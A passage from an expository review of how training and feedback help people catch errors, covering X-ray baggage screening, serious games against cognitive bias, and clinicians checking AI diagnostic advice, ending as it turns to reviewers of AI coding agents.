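Here s is the ratio of the two spreads, about 0.6 for X-ray images. Suppose a screener goes from catching 70% of threats with a 2% false alarm rate to catching 84% with a 10% false alarm rate. Her d' falls from 2.58 to 2.28, as though she had become worse at the task. Her dₐ barely changes, from 2.13 to 2.14, which indicates that she has only become more suspicious. Conversely, screeners who only became less suspicious could appear to have improved. The airport trial reported d' but withheld the catch and false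 alarm rates for security reasons, so outsiders cannot recalculate its results.

### An hour at the screen

European rules let screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes before a break or a change of task, to prevent their performance from declining. Buser tested that limit in a laboratory. One group of professional screeners worked for an hour without a break, and another rested for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work. Both groups maintained their detection performance for the full hour, and the breaks did not affect it.

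A four-month field study then followed screeners at a European airport who inspected images in a separate room for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their catch rate declined over a session only when they had to process many images a minute. As a session went on, they worked faster and rejected fewer bags. Buser interprets both studies as evidence of a shift in the criterion rather than a loss of sensitivity. He suggests that airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes.

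This means that a screener who misses more threats late in a busy session has probably not forgotten what a bomb looks like. Slowing down the belt might therefore help more than another lesson on bombs.

### Lasting knowledge and renewed expectations

Recurrent training mainly improves recognition, and this improvement may last after training ends, since a person who has learned what a detonator looks like doesn't need daily reminders. The airport trial didn't test this, because the screeners were still training every week when they took the later tests. The results at three and six months show that the benefit kept growing with continued practice, but not how much of it would remain six months after the last session.

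Projection mainly affects what screeners expect, and the laboratory evidence suggests that such expectations follow recent experience. The effect of Wolfe's bursts of frequent targets lasted for at least a block after the bursts ended. Airports never stop projecting fake threats, which renews the effect several times an hour. A high catch rate after four years of projection therefore doesn't show how long the effect would last if projection stopped.

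An airport could separate the two by switching projection off on some lanes for a few months and using covert tests to compare those lanes with the others. It would need to run many more covert tests than usual, since Buser's airport had about 2.5 usable ones per screener in four years.

### When the scanner also looks for bombs

Some newer scanners search for explosives automatically and mark the suspicious part of the image. A screener who uses one is checking a machine's results, and the scanner's errors can lead her to miss a bomb it did not mark or stop a harmless bag it marked. The four years of airport data do not cover this situation, because the machines had no automated explosives detection and the researchers left out data from the new systems that the airport was trying. Caruso and colleagues list computer-aided detection and AI cues among the factors that can alter the low-prevalence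 effect, so the earlier results may not fully apply to these scanners.

Ordinary projection would give a screener little practice at catching the scanner's misses. Suppose the software plants fake bombs in 2.9% of bags and the scanner marks nine in ten of those bombs. She would see an unmarked bomb in only 0.29% of bags, about one in 345, and nearly all of her successes would come from agreeing with a mark. In the Berlin experiments with a simulated spacecraft cabin, practice with one type of machine failure did not protect people against the other. If that holds here, the software would have to both plant bombs without marks and mark harmless bags.

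This has a drawback that conventional projection does not. If the software left half of the planted bombs unmarked, the screener would see an unmarked bomb in one of every 69 bags, but she would also come to believe that the scanner misses half of all bombs, when it really misses one in ten. She might then start to ignore marks that deserve her attention. Anyone who plants errors in an AI system's output faces the same choice between showing reviewers enough errors to keep them looking and giving them an accurate idea of how often the system is wrong.

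## Games that teach people to notice their own biases

Training with planted errors prepares people for the kinds of mistakes its designers thought to include. A more general approach is to correct the reasoning habits that lead people to accept wrong answers, in the hope that they will then judge any machine's output better. The best-tested training of this kind is a set of computer games that teach players to recognise and reduce six biases common in intelligence analysis. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded the games through its Sirius programme.

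| Bias | What it means | Example from a game or its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes | Testing whether honey improved a cake by baking another cake with honey |
| Fundamental attribution error | Explaining behaviour by personality and overlooking circumstances | Assuming that a student with an A in a hard course must be clever |
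| Bias blind spot | Thinking oneself less biased than other people | Rating the average student as more prone to a bias than oneself |
| Anchoring | Staying too close to the first number one hears | Guessing other people's phone use after a friend mentions hers |
| Representativeness | Judging by resemblance and ignoring how common things are | Expecting a well-dressed neighbour to join the expensive gym, which few neighbours use |
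| Projection | Overestimating how many people share one's views | A cat lover assuming that most people prefer cats |

The agency had in mind the American intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) quotes the official inquiry, which found that analysts had discounted evidence that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because it did not fit their theory. A doctor who explains away a blood result because it contradicts the computer's diagnosis makes a similar mistake.

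### Provoking a bias and then explaining it

In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player searches for a neighbour who has disappeared amid a fraud at the drug company where she works. In each of the game's three episodes, the player makes decisions that can reveal a bias.

*The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) describes how the sequel, *Missing: The Final Secret*, measures anchoring. Terry and the player run a news blog and wonder whether to build a Facebook app for it. Terry mentions that she spends about 30 hours a month on Facebook on her phone. She asks whether the average mobile user spends more or less time than that, and then asks for the number of hours. The true figure at the time was 11. The closer the player's guess is to 30, the more anchoring the game records.

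The explanation comes at the end of the episode, in an after-action review where experts define the biases, give examples from professional life and suggest remedies. For anchoring, players learn to notice the anchor, decide which way to move from it, and move further than feels necessary. The game also shows players how biased their decisions were and gives them practice questions with immediate feedback.

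In MACBETH, another of the games, the player is an intelligence analyst who has to work out the suspect, place and method of a planned terrorist attack. Players lose points for biased choices and can lose the mission because of them. In one version, players have only the lost points to learn from, while another also explains the biases and gives players short quizzes.

MACBETH's designers made players fail first because people who hear a warning about bias search their memory for occasions when they were biased, find none, and become more confident that they are fair. Bessarabova and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, expected players to find a record of their own biased decisions harder to dismiss. The game differs in this respect from the Berlin simulator, where trainees saw the machine fail.

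### Games compared with videos

Dunbar, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, had 703 people either play the game MACBETH or watch an instructional video. The game reduced confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error more than the video did when the game explained the biases explicitly and people played it repeatedly. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) interpret the results more cautiously in their systematic review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*. They found that every version of the training, including the video, reduced bias somewhat, and that the reductions were still there eight weeks later, but that no version was consistently the best. Two later MACBETH experiments, with 411 and 436 people, favoured the game more clearly.

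Bessarabova's team used the game to reduce the bias blind spot, also in 703 students. The students rated how prone they and the average student were to various biases, and their score was the gap between the two ratings. The average score fell from 2.76 before the game to 1.84 afterwards, and was 1.63 eight weeks later. The students also got better at identifying the bias in a written example, but most of that improvement faded. On average, they answered 1.04 of three questions correctly before playing, 1.45 afterwards and 1.16 after eight weeks.

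The smaller gap means that students became more willing to admit they were as biased as their peers, which is different from making better decisions. The experiment also had no untrained group, so some of the change may have come from answering similar questions several times. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, described in the Korteling review, people who watched a video on an unrelated subject also became less biased over eight weeks, though the games had a larger effect.

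*Testing the Power of Game Lessons* (Martey, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) studied CYCLES, a puzzle game whose nine rooms teach three of the biases. The researchers randomly assigned 480 students to play the game, which took 36 minutes on average, or to watch a professionally made 30-minute video. On their scales, 100 is the strongest possible bias, zero is no bias, and a negative score is bias in the opposite direction.

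| Average bias score | Before | Straight after | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental attribution error: game | 24 | −15 | 2 |
| Fundamental attribution error: video | 24 | 10 | 18 |
| Confirmation bias: game | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Confirmation bias: video | 22 | 23 | 17 |
| Bias blind spot: game | 14 | 11 | 10 |
| Bias blind spot: video | 10 | 12 | 5 |

Immediately after training, the game had reduced the fundamental attribution error and confirmation bias more than the video had. Eight weeks later, its advantage was reliable only for the fundamental attribution error, which concerns how people judge each other and has little to do with checking a machine. Players kept their improvement on confirmation bias, but video viewers had partly caught up. Only 184 of the 480 students completed the later test, so those who returned may not represent the rest.

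The score of −15 means that, after the game, players on average rejected explanations based on personality, even though such explanations are sometimes correct. In the example that Martey and colleagues give, test-takers say whether they agree that a student got an A because she is clever. If all ten questions were like this, someone who had merely learned to say no would appear to have improved.

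Morewedge and colleagues found a longer-lasting advantage for *Missing*. People who played it once reduced their overall bias by 46%, compared with 19% for those who watched a video. After eight weeks the reductions were 35% and 20%. The second *Missing* game, which covered the other three biases, reduced them by 32% at first and 24% after 12 weeks, compared with 26% and 19% for its video. By then the difference between game and video could have been due to chance. The games took about an hour, twice as long as the videos, and neither experiment included untrained people.

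The video taught people to name and tell apart the biases better than the game did, yet it reduced the biases less. Similarly, pilots who shut down an engine on a false fire warning knew the rule they had broken. The first *Missing* game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not taught, and after eight weeks players did about as well on those as on the ones they had practised. However, all the questions were in a questionnaire that people knew was a test.

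In *Effective mitigation of anchoring bias, projection bias*, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared a second CYCLES game with a video and found better results from the game. Because game designers may write tests that suit their own game, an independent group also wrote tests, which it did not show to the designers, and confirmed the main finding.

### Slides before the game

A game can overload beginners, who have to learn the controls, the story and the biases at the same time. *Training Anchoring and Representativeness Bias Mitigation through a Digital Game* (Lee, Dunbar and colleagues, 2016) therefore compared a game, a 14-minute slide lecture, and the lecture followed by the game. The 301 students took tests before training, right after it and four weeks later.

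Combining the slides with the game worked best. The combination reduced anchoring, and the effect was still there after four weeks, while neither the slides alone nor the game alone had a significant effect on anchoring. All three kinds of training made students rely less on stereotypes at first, but only the combination still did so after four weeks. On other tests, the combination had little or no advantage. All three groups improved equally at taking account of how common things are, and none reliably overcame the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely.

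Students in the combined group also had the most teaching, up to 74 minutes compared with 14 for the slides, which may explain some of their advantage. The anchoring test consisted of only one estimate each time, such as the number of jellybeans in a jar.

This game resembles a reviewer's work more than the other games do. Players receive pieces of intelligence, decide whether each is biased, and are then told whether they should have accepted or rejected it. Lee and colleagues measured the students' own biases, although they could have used these decisions to calculate a catch rate and a false rejection rate.

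### The racing case in Paris

All of these tests took place in surroundings that could remind people of the training. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training would still work without such reminders. HEC Paris, a business school, offered 318 graduate students in three programmes *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes* as free training in managerial decisions, and all but two volunteered. They played for 80 to 100 minutes at sessions spread over 20 days.

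The students also had to solve a business case in one of their regular courses. Nobody announced the case beforehand or linked it to the game, and different staff ran the two. After excluding students who might have known the case, the researchers compared 182 students who had already played the game when they solved it with 108 who had not.

The case put each student in charge of a motor-racing team whose engine might fail. Withdrawing from the race would be expensive, and the story and the potential winnings favoured racing. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, but revealed no clear pattern on its own. A second graph, with a different scale, showed the temperatures of races without failures. Anyone who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*,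 which broke apart after lifting off in cold weather in 1986.

Racing was the wrong choice, but 72.2% of the untrained students chose it, and so did most of the trained ones (58.8%). The training therefore changed the decision of about 13 students in 100, with a margin of error from roughly two to 24. Early versions of the paper describe the reduction as 29%, but the journal's abstract for the published version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, now gives 19%, which matches the relative reduction from 72.2% to 58.8%.

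The trained students had played the game an average of 18 days earlier. Of the 125 who had played it within the previous 11 days, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of the 57 who had played it 43 to 52 days earlier. Sellier and colleagues found no significant difference between these groups and concluded that the effect had not weakened. But the group with the longer delay was too small to show that it still did better than the untrained students, so the experiment is much better evidence of an effect after about a week than after six weeks.

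Students chose their own sessions, so keener or more careful ones may have played earlier. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game may have caused this. The effect remained when the researchers allowed for grades, reflective thinking and other differences. It also remained among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after, and who probably differed little in keenness. In that group, 48.0% of the trained students and 72.7% of the untrained ones chose to race. Random assignment would have been better, but comparing students who happened to play just before or just after the case is a reasonable substitute.

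In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, 1.45 on average compared with 2.07. They did not give significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature, the one fact that settled the case. The game seems to have made them less willing to argue for racing but no better at finding the evidence against it.

Greater caution could also explain why trained students withdrew from the race more often. Sellier and colleagues considered this and found that students' confidence in their decisions did not explain the effect, but a student can be unsure of a decision without being cautious about racing. A better test would have added a second case in which racing was the right choice. If trained students had withdrawn from that race more often too, it would suggest that the training had made them more reluctant to race rather than better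 at recognising when they should.

### How much evidence there is

Korteling and his co-authors looked for studies that measured bias at least 14 days after training, or that tested transfer to realistic behaviour outside the training. Of the 52 articles they screened, 12 met this standard. The share is low largely because 29 of the 52 did not properly study the reduction of cognitive bias, and 15 of those were not experiments. All 12 tested retention, but only the Paris experiment also tested transfer. Eleven of the 12 studied games or videos, mostly for the same few biases.

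Korteling and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. That is hard to dispute for transfer. The evidence for retention is respectable, with several games still showing effects on questionnaires after eight to 12 weeks, but no study in the review followed people for longer. Korteling and colleagues would like to see studies that last at least a year.

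They also dismiss the Paris result as marginal because they misread "about 19%" as the share of students in whom the lesson transferred. The figure is the relative fall in the share who chose to race. Their more serious objection is that the students may have learned only to look for contrary evidence whenever someone presents a hypothesis, without becoming less inclined in general to favour their own beliefs.

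A trick would be enough for an employer if reviewers used it at the right moments. A pharmacist who asks what would show each proposed dose to be wrong does not need to become more open-minded about politics. But it is hard to get her to ask on a busy afternoon, after 200 correct doses in a row.

### From human biases to machine errors

None of the experiments described above asked people to check a machine's output, so they don't show whether the games help people catch more machine errors. There are good reasons to doubt that the benefit would carry over automatically.

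Confirmation bias affects people who are testing an idea. A reviewer who has stopped opening patients' records is not testing anything, and a lesson in weighing evidence does not make her look at the records. This matters most for omission errors. If a prescribing program fails to warn that two drugs clash, the pharmacist has no claim to try to disprove. Skitka's lesson about automation bias also failed to reduce omission errors. Unlike a bonus, a game does not change the reviewer's incentives, and it does not teach her enough pharmacology to recognise a wrong dose.

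Commission errors are a more promising target. A wrong diagnosis on the screen can act as a hypothesis, and a reviewer trained to look for contrary evidence might ask which reading would rule it out. A proposed dose can also act as an anchor. The Berlin students who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis might have benefited from such training, because their problem was how they processed the evidence. That makes the training worth testing, though it may not work.

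The games teach players to respect base rates, meaning how common something is overall, and this lesson could backfire. Suppose one dose in 50 is wrong, and wrong doses are five times as likely as correct ones to look odd. An odd-looking dose then has about a 9% chance of being wrong. A pharmacist who has learned the lesson will correctly conclude that the dose is probably fine, and she may approve it without checking it. But if a check finds seven errors in ten and an undetected error costs £500, checking this dose saves about £32 on average, far more than the £2 it costs. She has to consider whether the risk justifies a check, even when the dose is probably right.

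The same training might also lead reviewers to reject more of a machine's correct output. Players of CYCLES overcorrected, rejecting too many explanations of one kind, and anyone who had become more reluctant to race would have done better on the Paris case.

Designers can also add game elements, such as points, feedback or a story, to the watch itself. Airport threat projection, with its instant feedback and running scores, already works somewhat this way. In the CYCLES experiment, Martey and colleagues compared versions with a rich or a minimal story and with detailed or plain graphics, and found no overall difference in learning. Morewedge and colleagues attribute the advantage of their games to personal feedback and practice. Feedback also helped Mackworth's observers stay alert, so it seems a safer choice than a story. But boredom is a bigger problem in a long watch than in an hour-long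 game, and a story might help there even though it taught the students nothing extra.

### Officer X's laptop

Singapore's Civil Service College has a game that deals directly with AI errors, called *C.H.A.O.S* (Crisis Handling AI Operations Squad). The player joins a fictional team of inspectors after Officer X publishes a report on food and nutrition and a journalist finds that its statistics do not exist in any real source. The player searches the emails, chats, files and AI assistant conversations on Officer X's laptop and has to identify five lapses in how the officer used AI. The game then shows a reconstruction of what happened, and the player picks five lessons for Officer X.

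The college's page for the game gives no results, and no evaluation seems to have appeared elsewhere. The game's subject is closer to a reviewer's job than anything in the IARPA games, but the player's task differs from that job in two ways. Players know from the start that the report is wrong and contains exactly five lapses, whereas an official reviewing an AI-written draft does not know whether it contains any errors. Players also look for someone else's lapses, which are easier to notice than their own because of the bias blind spot. The game tries to correct for this by asking players, before they begin, how they know that work published under their own name is right.

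The college could test whether the game works by giving officials AI-written drafts to approve a month later, without mentioning the game. Some drafts would contain invented statistics and others surprising but genuine ones. If officials who had played caught more of the invented statistics than colleagues who had not, and approved as many of the genuine ones, the game would have taught them to check.

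## Clinicians checking AI advice

The intelligence games teach general habits of reasoning. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis has years of medical training, and she may also have taken a course on AI. Either could help her catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers have often compared experienced clinicians with inexperienced ones, but they have done little to test whether the courses help.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

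In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, using the standard BI-RADS categories. The suggested category was right for the first ten images, which gave them reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

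| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misjudged more than half of the images. These figures do not include a comparison without suggestions, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing the help of a correct suggestion rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

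The researchers supplied the suggestions themselves and presented them as the output of an AI product that did not exist. The experiment therefore measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI, not how well they work with a real system. The readings also had no consequences for patients.

The error rate is also a problem, because 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would produce. With that many errors, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of images correctly. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong and each error were just as likely to mislead her, she would get about 78% right. But she would have less reason to check the system, so each error might be more likely to mislead her. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

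In actual screening, the benefits of AI can outweigh such errors. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. According to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026), the radiologists looked at each image before they saw the AI's marks on it, which may have helped them form their own opinion. These overall figures do not measure how well the radiologists did on the images that the AI got wrong.

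### What experience adds

The clearest recent evidence that experience protects people from AI mistakes comes from a study of 20 doctors training to be radiologists. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave them written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. About half of the estimates they saw were deliberately wrong. Ten of the doctors were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation.

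The early-stage residents recommended the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later, in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents scored 90.7% and 89.3%. When the AI underestimated the risk in a case that was cancer, fewer than half of the early-stage residents' recommendations were right.

The advanced residents did better than the early-stage residents with both correct and wrong AI estimates, which greater suspicion alone would not achieve. Their d' was about 2.6, compared with 0.6 for the early-stage residents, if a right answer despite a wrong estimate counts as a catch and a wrong answer despite a correct estimate counts as a false rejection. This use of the measure is rough, because a resident can give a wrong answer without having rejected the AI's estimate.

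The test may have overstated the residents' ability to catch the AI's mistakes. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, so anyone who could classify the case would notice that something was wrong. The residents also read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves. After each case, they had to rate their confidence in the AI's estimate, which may have prompted them to question it.

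Pathologists working with a real AI system made subtler mistakes. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025), eight pathologists examined 115 slides of larynx tissue twice, once with the AI's predictions and once without, at least two weeks apart. Overall, the AI helped, raising the share of invasive cancers they recognised from 82.7% to 88.8%.

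In 19 of the 312 AI-assisted reviews of cancer slides, both the AI and the pathologist missed the cancer. In five of these, the pathologist had recognised it when working without the AI. All the pathologists had received a tutorial and a written guide to the software, and the system had labelled its predictions for all the slides involved as low-confidence. Some of the less experienced pathologists still accepted its prediction that the tissue was normal or only mildly abnormal. Two specialists also missed a cancer, but they made the less dangerous mistake of diagnosing a severe precancerous change.

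Too much doubt also caused errors. In 15 other reviews, the AI correctly predicted cancer, usually with high confidence, but the pathologist overruled it and diagnosed a precancerous change. That is three times the number of reviews in which a pathologist recognised a cancer without the AI but missed it with the AI. A course that only made pathologists more suspicious of the AI could have led them to miss more cancers.

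In radiography, experience made a smaller difference. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations. When it was wrong, its feedback lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Each participant saw three examinations, many of them on a phone, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The drops were much smaller than those in the mammography experiment, perhaps because participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

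Experience does not always change how clinicians respond to AI advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) studied radiologists who gave a second opinion on mammograms. The direction of the AI's effect did not differ strongly between more and less experienced radiologists.

The protection is also doubtful when the AI overlooks something. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten professionals who read mammograms for Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, the drop reflects more than the loss of good advice. The experiment was small and contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does, but it suggests professional readers are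 also prone to omission errors.

These results are easier to reconcile if experience mainly affects q, the chance that a check reveals an error. A novice may look carefully at a tumour and not recognise it, whereas an expert who looks will often see that the AI is wrong. Anyone can learn to read a gauge in a few minutes, which may be why professional pilots were about as complacent as novices in the simulator experiments. But expertise does not make a radiologist search an unmarked part of an image, so she can still miss a tumour there.

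### Losing skill by using AI

If expertise protects clinicians, it matters whether working with AI erodes it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence on this. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The AI highlights possible adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

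The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. Allowing for sampling error, this six-point fall could be as small as about two points or as large as 11. Doctors who had become used to the AI's highlighting may have searched less carefully without it. But the patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of centres without AI. It does not show whether the decline lasted beyond three months, or whether some practice without AI would have prevented it.

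### A 20-hour course on AI

Medical experience takes years to acquire, so a short course on AI would be a much quicker form of protection against its mistakes. The main evidence on such courses comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). The trial recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

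Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary medical resources. For 22 of the physicians, the recommendations contained no errors. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. They meant these errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three physicians scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from.

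| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Both groups were offered sound advice on the other three cases, so most of the difference presumably arose on the three with errors, where it would have been roughly twice as large. Only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so its wrong recommendations could not have misled the rest.

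The trial shows that physicians can complete a substantial course on AI, including instruction in evaluating its output, and still follow its errors. Skitka's students also followed an automated system's errors after a much shorter lesson on automation bias. Like the mammography experiment, though, the trial compared good advice with bad, so it does not show how much worse the misled physicians did than they would have done without AI.

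The study also cannot show what effect the course had, because every participant had taken it. These physicians lost 14 points when ChatGPT made errors. If untrained physicians would have lost 28 points from the same errors, the course halved the loss. If they would also have lost 14, it made no difference. If they would have lost only seven, it did harm, perhaps by making physicians more willing to rely on ChatGPT.

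To measure the effect of the course, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take it or not, then give half of each group flawed advice. The effect would be the difference between the two groups' losses. Measuring it would require many more participants. The margin of error on the 14-point loss was 5.7 points either way. If a second trial of the same size measured the loss in untrained physicians with the same precision, the margin on the difference would be √2 × 5.7, or about eight points. Even with 88 physicians, researchers could easily miss the effect of a course that cut the loss from 20 points to 14.

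Such a trial should also test whether training makes physicians reject good advice. The physicians in Pakistan usually reached the right diagnosis when the advice was sound, so the course had evidently not taught them to dismiss ChatGPT altogether. Other doctors may make too little use of a good model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 American physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

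### Comparing trained with untrained clinicians

Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026 and found one randomised trial that bears on whether AI training protects clinicians, the Pakistan trial. The review describes no trial that told clinicians which of an AI's outputs had been wrong and then tested them on new ones, and none that tested them again weeks after a course. A single author selected the studies and left out preprints, so other trials may exist. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* (2025) also recruited only trained physicians, 60 in all, and tested whether giving them a language model helped, not whether the training did.

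One experiment did include a comparison group, although its intervention was much smaller than a course. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (2024) asked some physicians to calibrate their trust in an AI's lists of possible diagnoses while they worked. These physicians were no more accurate than those who did not, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The exercise did not tell them when they were trusting the AI too much. It is hard to learn how far to trust an adviser without finding out when it was wrong, so the result is weak evidence about training that includes such feedback.

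*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026), a non-randomised study at a Romanian hospital, found that nurses trained in AI governance were more likely than other nurses to follow the correct procedure when using an AI system that warns of deteriorating patients. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the data to make the groups more comparable. Nurses can also follow the procedure without noticing that a warning is false or missing.

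*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through cases with a chatbot. They still could not reliably tell when the AI had helped them and when it had misled them. Students at that stage have little clinical knowledge to check its advice against, so this kind of practice might work better later in their training.

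Many courses are never tested this way. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital residents prompted a language model about a fictional patient, compared the answers and learned a method for appraising them. After the workshop, the share who felt confident in appraising AI output rose from 60.4% to 79.5%, and the share concerned about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%. But 53 residents answered the first survey and only 44 the second, and the anonymous answers could not be matched, so part of the change may reflect who replied. More importantly, nobody tested whether the residents had become better at finding errors. If they had not, their new confidence could make them less careful.

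Teaching clinicians about AI may also not be enough. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. If doctors follow bad advice whoever gives it, they may need practice in checking advice in general more than lessons on how a language model works.

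### A traffic light for trained physicians

After the trial in Pakistan, the same group tested a change to the screen. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating shown was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

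Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, with a margin of error from about 1 to 14 points. The cues helped people who had already taken a course. Because the benchmark figure and the traffic light appeared together, the trial can't show whether the figure contributed anything or the traffic light accounted for the whole improvement.

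The errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect, because the researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's advice and there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, perhaps because they were trained on similar texts. The light would then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who had learned to rely on it might check less than before.

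### Recommendations without trials

Although the evidence is thin, many medical authors confidently recommend AI education. Conti and colleagues call targeted training programmes essential for reducing certain errors in breast imaging. They suggest that clinicians study examples of cognitive bias, take part in simulations and discuss past mistakes with colleagues. These ideas are sensible, but the paper describes no trial in which such training helped radiologists catch an AI's errors.

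Some recommendations for training rest on evidence of the problem alone. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) cites a randomised study in which a biased AI model made clinicians less accurate, and explanations of its output did not fully solve the problem. The paper concludes that clinicians need training. The study shows why some safeguard is necessary, but not that training would be effective.

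The guidance for sonographers (who carry out ultrasound scans) in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) also makes AI literacy a condition of using the technology, but it is more transparent about the basis for its advice. It labels each recommendation as based on a professional requirement, a consensus, direct evidence from ultrasound, evidence from another field or the author's own judgement, so a hospital can see which parts of a course rest on research. Sánchez proposes that doctors list their own diagnoses in writing before consulting an AI and regularly practise without it, and similarly acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated how this affects their diagnostic performance.

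The sepsis review also recommends simulations in which the AI's advice is deliberately wrong, and others have proposed running such drills in hospitals. These drills have better support than lectures on AI, because students in the Berlin simulator checked a diagnostic aid more thoroughly after they had experienced its failures. But more thorough checking may not be enough for doctors, who can look at all the evidence and still be unable to tell whether the AI is right.

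## People reviewing the work of AI agents and language models

Programmers are better placed than doctors to check an AI's work, because they can run its code and see what it does. A doctor often cannot tell whether an AI's diagnosis is right until the patient gets better or worse. But programmers increasingly review code they had no part in writing. An AI coding agent takes a request, plans the work, edits the files and returns code that looks finished.

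### Code that passed its checks

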